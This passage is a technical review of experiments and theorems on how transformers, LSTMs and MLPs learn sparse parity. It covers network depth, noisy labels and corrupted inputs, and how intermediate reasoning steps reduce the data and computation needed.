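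Deep models may also be harder to optimise. A general difficulty would lower training accuracy, as it did for full parity on 40 bits. The deep models fitted their training labels on sparse parity, so any difficulty must have affected the search for the relevant bits more than memorisation. The gap in results between small and large training sets widens with depth, which suggests that deep models do have more trouble with this search, but also that they benefit most from small training sets.

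### Later experiments on depth

No one appears to have repeated the 2022 comparison. Peters and colleagues used one to six layers. Paren always used three, after preliminary tests in which adding width helped much more than adding depth. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) used a 12-layer transformer for a variant of sparse parity, but did not vary the depth. Ma's eight-layer transformers learned running parity on 11-bit strings from 1,280 examples, so a model of that depth can at least learn a related task from a small training set.

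Depth has helped feed-forward networks learn parity. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) describes a set of parity tasks in which harder ones build on easier ones. The table gives the results for 40 runs of each network.

| Hidden layers | Width | Weights | Runs that converged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 9,090 | 19 of 40 |
| 1 | 361 | 25,633 | 16 of 40 |
| 2 | 128 | 25,602 | 27 of 40 |

The two larger networks have almost the same number of weights, so the extra layer probably made the difference. Networks with two hidden layers also converged faster. But a second layer is obviously useful when one task builds on another, whereas finding some of the relevant bits in a single sparse parity gives no intermediate result to build on.

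The other recent evidence comes from grokking on tasks other than parity, and it is mixed. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained feed-forward networks of different depths with five random seeds each. Four of the five runs generalised at depth 2, none at depth 4, and three at depth 8 within 400,000 steps. The depth-8 networks had layer normalisation and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The study concludes that these features are necessary and sufficient for grokking at greater depths. This conclusion is too strong because the comparison changes depth and design together. The difference between depths 4 and 8 could also be due to chance. If success were equally likely at both depths and three of the ten runs succeeded, all three would be at depth 8 about one time in 12.

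Transformers already have residual connections and layer normalisation, so they may cope better with depth. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) reports that a 48-layer transformer generalised on modular arithmetic after a long plateau, much like a two-layer model. Measurements of each layer's contribution showed that the deep model effectively bypassed about 40 of its layers. Residual connections make this possible because a layer that adds almost nothing passes on its input nearly unchanged.

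In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that grokking diminishes in transformers on modular arithmetic as the number of layers increases. They interpret this as a possible sign that deeper transformers can hold more knowledge. Grokking could diminish because the models generalise sooner or because they fail to generalise, so this observation doesn't establish that depth causes overfitting.

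The 48-layer result on modular arithmetic shows that depth does not always cause overfitting, although this may not fully carry over to sparse parity. A new experiment on sparse parity would need a learning rate tuned separately for each depth and enough training to detect late generalisation.

### Wrong labels

A model can fit incorrect training labels only by memorising them. Bhattamishra and colleagues flipped each training label with a fixed probability between 5% and 20%, leaving the validation labels correct. On the parity of four bits out of 40, transformers still reached perfect validation accuracy, while their training accuracy levelled off at the share of correct labels.

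For example, with 30,000 examples and a 10% error rate, about 3,000 labels are wrong. If a model has learned the rule, its predictions differ from exactly those labels, so it scores 90% on the training set and 100% on the validation set. LSTMs instead fitted the wrong labels along with the right ones and stayed at chance on new strings.

In some cases, the transformers began to fit the wrong labels after many further steps. They learned the rule first and then memorised the exceptions, which is the reverse of the order in grokking.

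Unlike a model that has memorised its examples, one that has learned the rule from noisy data still has training error, because its predictions disagree with the wrong labels. Those labels follow no pattern, so the model can reduce this error only by memorising them.

This late memorisation need not reduce accuracy on new strings by much. New 40-bit strings rarely resemble any training string closely, so a model could in principle store 3,000 exceptions and apply the rule everywhere else. Bhattamishra and colleagues describe the models as overfitting to the noise, but the text gives no figures for the loss in validation accuracy. It also doesn't compare depths, which would help test whether deeper models memorise more readily.

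A simple calculation suggests why the rule was still detectable despite the wrong labels. If a share η of the labels is wrong at random, every correlation with the label is multiplied by 1 − 2η, so it keeps 80% of its size when 10% of labels are wrong and 60% when 20% are. The number of examples needed to detect a weak correlation grows with the inverse square of that factor, so it rises to about 1.6 times the noiseless number at 10% noise and 2.8 times at 20%. Without noise, transformers could learn this task from 2,500 examples, and 30,000 is 12 times as many, well above either increase.

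That calculation applies to any method that relies on averages, so it does not explain why transformers find the rule before they memorise while LSTMs do not.

Transformers also tolerated wrong labels on functions other than parity. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that, with 10% of labels wrong, transformers could learn every function of three bits in 50-bit strings. Transformers also generalised perfectly on all ten datasets generated from random functions of five bits among 50. LSTMs reached 100% accuracy on the training set but struggled to exceed 75% on new strings.

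### Corrupted inputs

Peters and colleagues put the errors in the strings instead of the labels. They drew a random string, computed its label, and then flipped each bit independently with probability p. They trained the model on the corrupted strings with the original labels to test whether it would learn the correct rule for clean strings.

The sparse parity experiments used 5,000 training examples of 20 bits each, four of them relevant. At each noise level, 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs were trained with varied settings. A run counted as successful if it reached at least 95% accuracy on clean strings. Both architectures failed in many runs. They did about equally well without noise, but once the strings contained errors, transformers succeeded more often and LSTMs almost never did.

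#### Why parity is a special case

Flips of two relevant bits cancel out, so the original label matches the parity of the corrupted string whenever an even number of the k relevant bits have flipped. The probability of this is

½ · (1 + (1 − 2p)ᵏ).

The flips are independent of the corrupted string that the model sees, so for parity this noise is equivalent to flipping labels at random. The table gives the resulting share of wrong labels.

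| Chance of each bit flipping | 4 relevant bits | 10 relevant bits | 40 relevant bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 27.7% |
| 5% | 17.2% | 32.6% | 49.3% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 44.6% | 49.99% |
| 20% | 43.5% | 49.7% | 50.0% |

The share stays below half as long as p does, so the parity of the corrupted string is still the best guess at the label. A model that minimises its error on corrupted strings therefore also learns the right rule for clean ones. Peters and colleagues call functions with this property "self-predicting". The majority vote of an odd number of bits also has it, and transformers learned such majorities well. On three sparse majority tasks, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs even at modest noise levels.

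Even when noise leaves the optimum correct, it makes the parity harder to learn. Flipping 10% of the input bits raises the number of examples needed for a four-bit parity about sixfold, and flipping 20% raises it about sixtyfold, by the same inverse-square estimate as for wrong labels.

#### Why most other functions are different

For many functions, the best rule for corrupted strings is wrong on some clean ones. Suppose the label is 1 if either of two bits is 1, and each bit then flips with probability 30%. If the corrupted string is 00, the probability that the original was 00 is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so the better guess is 1. The better guess is also 1 for the other three patterns, so the best strategy on the corrupted data is to always answer 1, which is wrong on a quarter of clean strings.

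Wrong labels do not cause this problem, because as long as fewer than half of them are wrong, the more common label for each string is still the correct one, whatever the function. This explains why transformers could learn random five-bit functions from noisy labels but failed on similar functions with noisy inputs.

Peters and colleagues trained transformers on 3,200 random functions, each depending on at least five bits of a ten-bit string, with bits flipped at rates of up to 30%. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on corrupted strings and overfitted little. But they failed on clean strings for most of the functions, and succeeded only when the best rule for corrupted strings had nearly the same error and sensitivity as the true rule. At flip rates below about 10%, the two rules were usually identical, so the failures depended on fairly heavy noise.

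In these experiments, the best rule for corrupted strings was never more sensitive than the true function. Corruption blurs neighbouring strings together, which tends to smooth the rule. For random functions of many bits, the average sensitivity of the best rule is about

(n/π) · arccos(2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²)).

This is half the string length when the flip rate p is 0, but 0.43 of the string length when p is 10% and 0.24 when p is 30%. Peters and colleagues found a few specially constructed exceptions in which noise makes the best rule more sensitive.

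Peters and colleagues blame the failures partly on transformers' preference for functions of low sensitivity. The random functions are weak evidence for this, because the true rule usually also had a higher error on corrupted data, so even a learner with no preference for simple functions would have reason to reject it. The way they chose models weakens the evidence further, because they evaluated each model at the point where its accuracy on corrupted validation strings was highest.

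#### The trap experiment

To separate the two causes, Peters and colleagues looked for a function whose true rule does almost as well on corrupted strings as the best rule for those strings. They chose a flip rate of 20% and a function of eight bits among 14, whose label is 1 if exactly three or four of the eight bits are ones.

Unlike the true rule, the best rule for corrupted strings also gives label 1 when two bits are ones. By direct calculation, it is right on about 62.4% of corrupted strings, compared with 62.0% for the true rule, and its average sensitivity is 2.6 instead of 3.5.

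The transformers moved towards the less sensitive rule and failed to learn the true one. LSTMs also failed, but by memorising their training examples.

Peters and colleagues then added a term to the loss that was approximately −λ times the model's sensitivity. Because of the minus sign, this term penalises functions of low sensitivity, although the abstract describes it as a penalty on high-sensitivity solutions. With λ near 1, transformers could learn the true function. The method worked only for a narrow range of λ, and it did not help with a majority of four bits among 30 at a flip rate of 32%, where the true rule is much less accurate on corrupted strings than the best rule.

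The result supports the idea that a preference for low sensitivity can determine which of two rules a transformer learns when both fit the data almost equally well. Sparse parity doesn't need this correction, because its true rule is already the best one for corrupted strings.

### Noise and larger parities

Paren compared transformers with feed-forward networks on noisy parities in which half the bits are relevant. The parity agreed with the label in 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of examples, depending on the dataset. To create an error, Paren flipped a single relevant bit, which has the same effect as a wrong label. The share of errors therefore did not grow with the length of the string, as it would if every bit could flip.

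Transformers tolerated the noise better than MLPs, but MLPs coped better with larger parities. The MLPs often memorised noisy training sets, but with little noise they learned larger parities as the training set grew. More data made the transformers even more tolerant of noise but helped them little with large parities. In this comparison, the number of training steps grew with the number of examples. With a fixed number of steps, transformers again did worse once the training set became too large.

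Some of the transformer's advantage over the MLP could come from weight decay and dropout, which only the transformer used. Both methods discourage memorisation. Dropout randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training. The transformer also had about 35 times as many weights as the MLP at the same width setting, which might be expected to make memorisation easier.

Weight decay was probably too weak to matter, because Paren's settings shrink an unused weight by only about 3% over the longest runs of 300,000 steps. Dropout is a more serious concern, because it affected a tenth of the values at every step. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that dropout and a penalty on large weights did not stop LSTMs from memorising sparse parities, and that stronger settings only kept them from fitting the training data. MLPs may respond differently, and Paren did not test them with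 dropout.

A shortage of weights is unlikely to explain why the transformers had difficulty with larger parities. On fresh samples, an MLP with about 2,000 weights reliably learned parities of up to 18 bits, while a transformer with about 40,000 weights had difficulty with 8-bit ones.

Paren also tested whether models would learn easy but unreliable rules. The inputs contained five short parities that each matched the label 60% of the time, and a sixth that always matched it. A majority vote of the five short parities would be right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both the MLPs and the transformers fitted nearly all their training labels, but had trouble using the reliable parity once it had ten or more bits. Training on fresh samples improved the MLPs' accuracy, but the transformers often did worse, even with 100,000 steps.

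In a harder version, the inputs contained five parities of 4 to 12 bits, and the longer ones were more reliable. With 8,000 examples, a narrow transformer reached about 78% accuracy on new inputs, far above the best MLP's. With larger training sets, the MLPs did better, and the transformers never fitted all their training labels.

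## How intermediate steps change the sample requirement

Most of the experiments so far trained transformers only on strings and their final labels, and the transformers had difficulty once a parity had ten or more relevant bits. Training can also include the intermediate results of the calculation, so that the model learns to write them out before the answer. With this step-by-step supervision, or chain of thought, a one-layer transformer has learned the parity of all the bits in a 100-bit string.

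### An example with three relevant bits

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses partial parities as the intermediate steps: the parity of the first relevant bit, then of the first two, and so on. In the paper's example, bits 1, 2 and 4 of a five-bit string are relevant. Without steps, the training sequence for the string 01010 is the string, a marker that is also written 0, and the answer. With steps, three partial parities follow the marker, and the last is the answer.

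| Step | Previous result | New bit | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (the marker) | Bit 1 is 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Bit 2 is 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Bit 4 is 1 | 0 |

Each intermediate result is the XOR of the previous result and one new bit. The previous result is always the latest token, so the model only has to find the new bit. After training, the model generates each result itself and uses it as input for the next step.

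### What the steps give away

Among strings with the same previous result, the next result correlates perfectly with one relevant bit and not at all with the others. The final label of a larger parity doesn't correlate with any single bit, and the statistical query bound assumes a learner that sees only such labels. A learner that also receives the steps is solving an easier problem, because they reveal the relevant bits one at a time, so its success does not contradict the hardness results.

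For four relevant bits among 40, a learner given only final labels has 91,390 possible sets to choose from. If it is also given the four intermediate results, it can test 40 positions for each, or 160 possibilities. For ten relevant bits among 1,000, the intermediate results reduce the number of possibilities from 2.6 × 10²³ to 10,000.

Intermediate steps mainly make the search easier, and have a much smaller effect on the number of examples needed to determine the answer. In the 40-bit case, 14 random examples with steps identify all four positions with at least 99% probability, compared with 24 without steps. For trained transformers the reduction is much larger, because without steps they need thousands of extra examples to detect the weak signal in the final label.

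### Measured growth with and without steps

Wen and colleagues trained transformers on fresh samples and counted how many examples each model had seen when it first reached 100% validation accuracy, up to a limit of 10 million. On 30-bit strings with one to four relevant bits, the number of examples needed grew exponentially with the number of relevant bits when the training data had no intermediate steps. Including the steps made it far lower for every combination of one to four layers and one to four attention heads.

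The difference was larger on 100-bit strings. Without steps, a one-layer transformer with a single head exceeded the limit once there were four relevant bits. With steps, it learned every parity tested, from 20 to 100 relevant bits, and the number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of relevant bits.

Because the samples were fresh, this count includes those used up by slow optimisation and does not give the smallest training set that would be enough. Wen and colleagues showed how much this matters by training on a fixed set of 10,000 examples of a parity of six bits among 20. Without intermediate steps, transformers could not learn this parity from fresh samples, but almost all of them learned it within 1,000 passes through the fixed set. With steps, five passes were enough. Both kinds of model trained on the same number of distinct strings, so the steps saved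 computation here, by a factor of up to 200.

The experiment also reproduced the small-versus-large gap. Without steps, a four-layer model learned the task from 50,000 repeated examples but failed with a million.

### A theorem with almost linear growth

Wen and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn parity with steps from a number of examples that grows in proportion to the string length n, apart from logarithmic factors. It needs only a constant number of training steps. Learning happens in three stages:

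1. The feed-forward layer picks up the correlation between each result and its new bit, treating the two possible previous results separately.
2. This correlation gives attention a strong gradient towards the relevant position, and nearly all the attention moves there.
3. The feed-forward layer learns to combine the new bit with the previous result.

The first stage would fail without steps, because no single bit correlates with the final label.

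Under a companion theorem for training without intermediate steps, a model learning a parity of k out of n bits needs a number of examples exponential in k to do better than chance. This holds if the model has less than about n·k bits of memory and makes only a constant number of passes over the data. The same simplified transformer can represent these parities, so the obstacle is learning them. The success after 1,000 passes is compatible with the theorem, which does not cover that many passes.

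The theorem with steps applies only to very long strings. It requires k to lie between n/log⁵(n/δ) and n/log⁴(n/δ), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. With natural logarithms and δ = 0.1, the upper limit is below 1 for strings shorter than about 23,000 bits, so no k qualifies. The evidence for ordinary lengths therefore comes from the experiments.

Those experiments found the attention pattern that the theorem predicts. In a one-layer model trained with intermediate steps on 20 relevant bits among 40, each output attended mainly to the relevant bit for that step. Wen and colleagues also measured how widely attention was spread in a model learning the parity of three bits among 30. Attention became concentrated at about the time accuracy jumped, both with and without steps. In the failed run with a million examples, it stayed spread out.

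### Learning from gradients alone

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2025) proves an impossibility result without intermediate steps and a positive result with them.

Earlier theorems assumed gradients averaged over all strings. The impossibility result extends them to a finite training set, and it applies when the number of relevant bits grows in proportion to the string length. If the training set is exponentially large and each gradient may contain an exponentially small error, a learner that uses only polynomially many gradients does almost no better than always outputting 0. A weaker version holds for training sets of polynomial size.

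This theorem allows errors chosen to hide the signal, so it does not show that ordinary rounding errors would have the same effect. It also does not cover learners that compare individual examples, as Gaussian elimination does. The guarantee of failure gets stronger as the training set grows, because chance correlations between different parities in a small set give the gradient more information about which one is correct.

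For the positive result, Kim and Suzuki use a tree of two-bit parities instead of a running parity. With four relevant bits, the model computes the parity of one pair, then of the other, and then combines the two results. The same one-layer transformer computes each value, taking its own earlier outputs as input. In the ±1 notation, the average of two values is 0 if they differ and +1 or −1 if they are equal, so the transformer's feed-forward layer, which is fixed, only has to map 0 to −1 and both +1 and −1 to +1. Training has to find which two positions each step should attend to.

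#### With correct values as input

In teacher forcing, the model receives the correct earlier results as input during training, even if its own would have been wrong. Kim and Suzuki prove that a single gradient update is then enough to learn parity, given slightly more than order n² examples.

The proof works because the product of a step's label and its two correct inputs is 1 in every example. For a wrong pair of inputs, the product's average over m examples differs from 0 only by chance, by about 1/√m. The gradient is therefore larger at the two correct positions, and one very large update moves nearly all the attention there.

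For 40-bit strings, n² is 1,600, although the theorem leaves out constant factors. The matching impossibility result, for gradients of the same precision, holds only for training sets of more than order n¹¹ examples, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ at this length. The gap between learning with and without intermediate steps has therefore been proved only for enormous training sets.

#### With the model's own values as input

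Without teacher forcing, the model has to build on its own earlier results, so an error in one value carries into every value that depends on it. Kim and Suzuki prove that the model can still learn in log₂ k updates, one for each level of the tree, where k is the number of relevant bits. For 32 relevant bits, that is five updates.

The model no longer receives the correct intermediate values as input, but the loss still compares every step with its correct value. The proof also requires extra unlabelled strings, a filter that blocks later steps until the earlier ones carry information, and rounding of the weights after each update.

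In experiments with 100,000 strings of 64 bits, 32 of them relevant, the model trained only on final labels learned nothing, and adding layers did not help. With teacher forcing, the model solved the task. When it used its own earlier results without the filter, its predictions of many intermediate values improved, but its final answers never did. With the filter, it learned the levels one after another and solved the task.

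Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* that this level-by-level learning can occur without the extra strings. Their model instead has a built-in mask that determines which level of the tree each step reads from.

### Who can write the steps

Writing the steps for a sparse parity requires knowing the relevant bits, and anyone who knows them could simply tell the learner which they are. These results therefore show that a transformer can learn an already known procedure from few examples, but not that it can discover a hidden rule from fewer examples.

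The objection is weaker for full parity, where every bit is relevant and anyone who knows the rule can write the steps. The steps replace one highly sensitive function with a series of simple ones. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* gives an upper bound on the error for full parity that grows linearly with string length when training includes steps, but exponentially when it does not. The exponential bound might be too pessimistic, so the result explains why steps help but does not prove that they are necessary.

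Lyu and colleagues prove that a transformer can learn all the steps in one update without being shown them, if it receives a reward for each step that follows correctly from the one before. However, whoever gives the reward must still know which bits belong in that step.

A reward for the final answer alone requires no such knowledge, but it provides very little information. Lyu and colleagues show that the variance of the gradient across all possible parities is at most M/2ⁿ, where M limits how strongly the model's output responds to its weights. For 40 bits, 2ⁿ is about 1.1 trillion, so the gradient is nearly the same whichever bits are relevant. If the learner knows that four bits are relevant, the same argument gives a bound of M/91,390, which is small but far easier to detect.

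The order of the steps also matters. If half the examples add the relevant bits in one order and half in another, the change from one intermediate result to the next may have a correlation of ½ with the bits at two positions, instead of 1 with the bit at a single position. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) found that mixed orders slowed training on parity. They also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that another class of functions can remain computationally hard to learn when the correct steps come from two sources, even though steps from either source alone would make learning easy.

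### When only some examples include steps

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on full parity of 50 bits, with intermediate steps in only a fraction p of the examples. The models learned to reproduce this mixture, writing out correct steps and the right answer with probability p, and otherwise answering without steps and being right half the time. With p = 25%, accuracy was therefore 62.5%.

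When the models always chose the most likely next token, accuracy was at chance for p below about one third and perfect above it. The first token is usually the first bit, which is the correct first step. At the second token, the model continues with probability 2p/(1 + p) and otherwise stops. The threshold arises because continuing is more likely than stopping only if p exceeds one third.

Reinforcement learning then solved the task quickly, in most cases even with a reward for the final answer alone. In the simplest version, the model trains again on its own correct outputs. This keeps all the outputs with steps but only half of the short ones, so the odds of writing out the steps double each round. One round raises a share of 25% to 40%, which is above the threshold, while a share of 1% takes six rounds to pass it.

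This does not conflict with Lyu and colleagues' result, because the model had already learned the steps from examples and the reward only had to make it use them more often.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves, for the different task of following a path through a graph, that a transformer can learn the intermediate steps from a reward for the final answer. This works only if enough of the training examples need few steps. An ordinary training set for sparse parity has no such examples, because every label depends on all the relevant bits.

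### Removing the steps after training

A model trained with steps usually cannot answer without them. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers that computed full parity perfectly at every length tested, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the steps. A transformer can compute parity in a single pass, so this failure does not show a limit on what transformers can represent. Other models had to output every partial parity in a single pass, as in Ma's running parity task, without reading their results back. They succeeded in 15 of 18 runs, so intermediate labels can help even when the model does not use its own results as input.

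Gradually removing the intermediate steps during training can produce a model that answers without them. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, prove this for a hidden parity and a simplified one-layer transformer whose feed-forward layer already converts a count into its parity. Training starts with all the steps and removes them one at a time, earliest first. By the end, the model computes the parity correctly for every string in one pass. Each phase needs a batch of order n³ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

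Another experiment tested the idea on MLPs, with 12 relevant bits out of 25 and 10% of the final labels wrong. Networks trained directly on the labels failed, but networks given the partial parities as extra inputs learned the rule as those inputs were gradually removed. The trained networks work without the partial parities, but providing them during training requires knowing which bits are relevant.

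### Learning without supplied steps

Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, trained a one-layer transformer on a parity of ten bits among 20. They made the strings harder in 20 phases. Only the first bit varied in the first phase, the first two in the second, and so on, while the remaining bits stayed fixed. With each phase, the model could also produce one more intermediate vector, which it read back as input. They supplied no intermediate results to show what these vectors should contain.

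Accuracy stayed almost perfect through all 20 phases. When the model was trained on the same sequence of strings without the intermediate vectors, accuracy fell steadily as more bits were added. Without either the vectors or the sequence, it stayed at 50%. The vectors were therefore essential, and the model learned to use them on its own.

The order of the strings still reveals the relevant bits. When a new bit starts to vary, the labels show whether they depend on it, so each phase provides information about one new bit, much as a written step does. Preparing this data does not require knowing the relevant bits, but it does require obtaining labels for chosen strings. A learner with that ability could find the relevant bits directly by flipping each of the 20 bits in a single string and checking whether the label changes. The hardness results do not cover this case because they assume that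 the learner cannot choose its strings.
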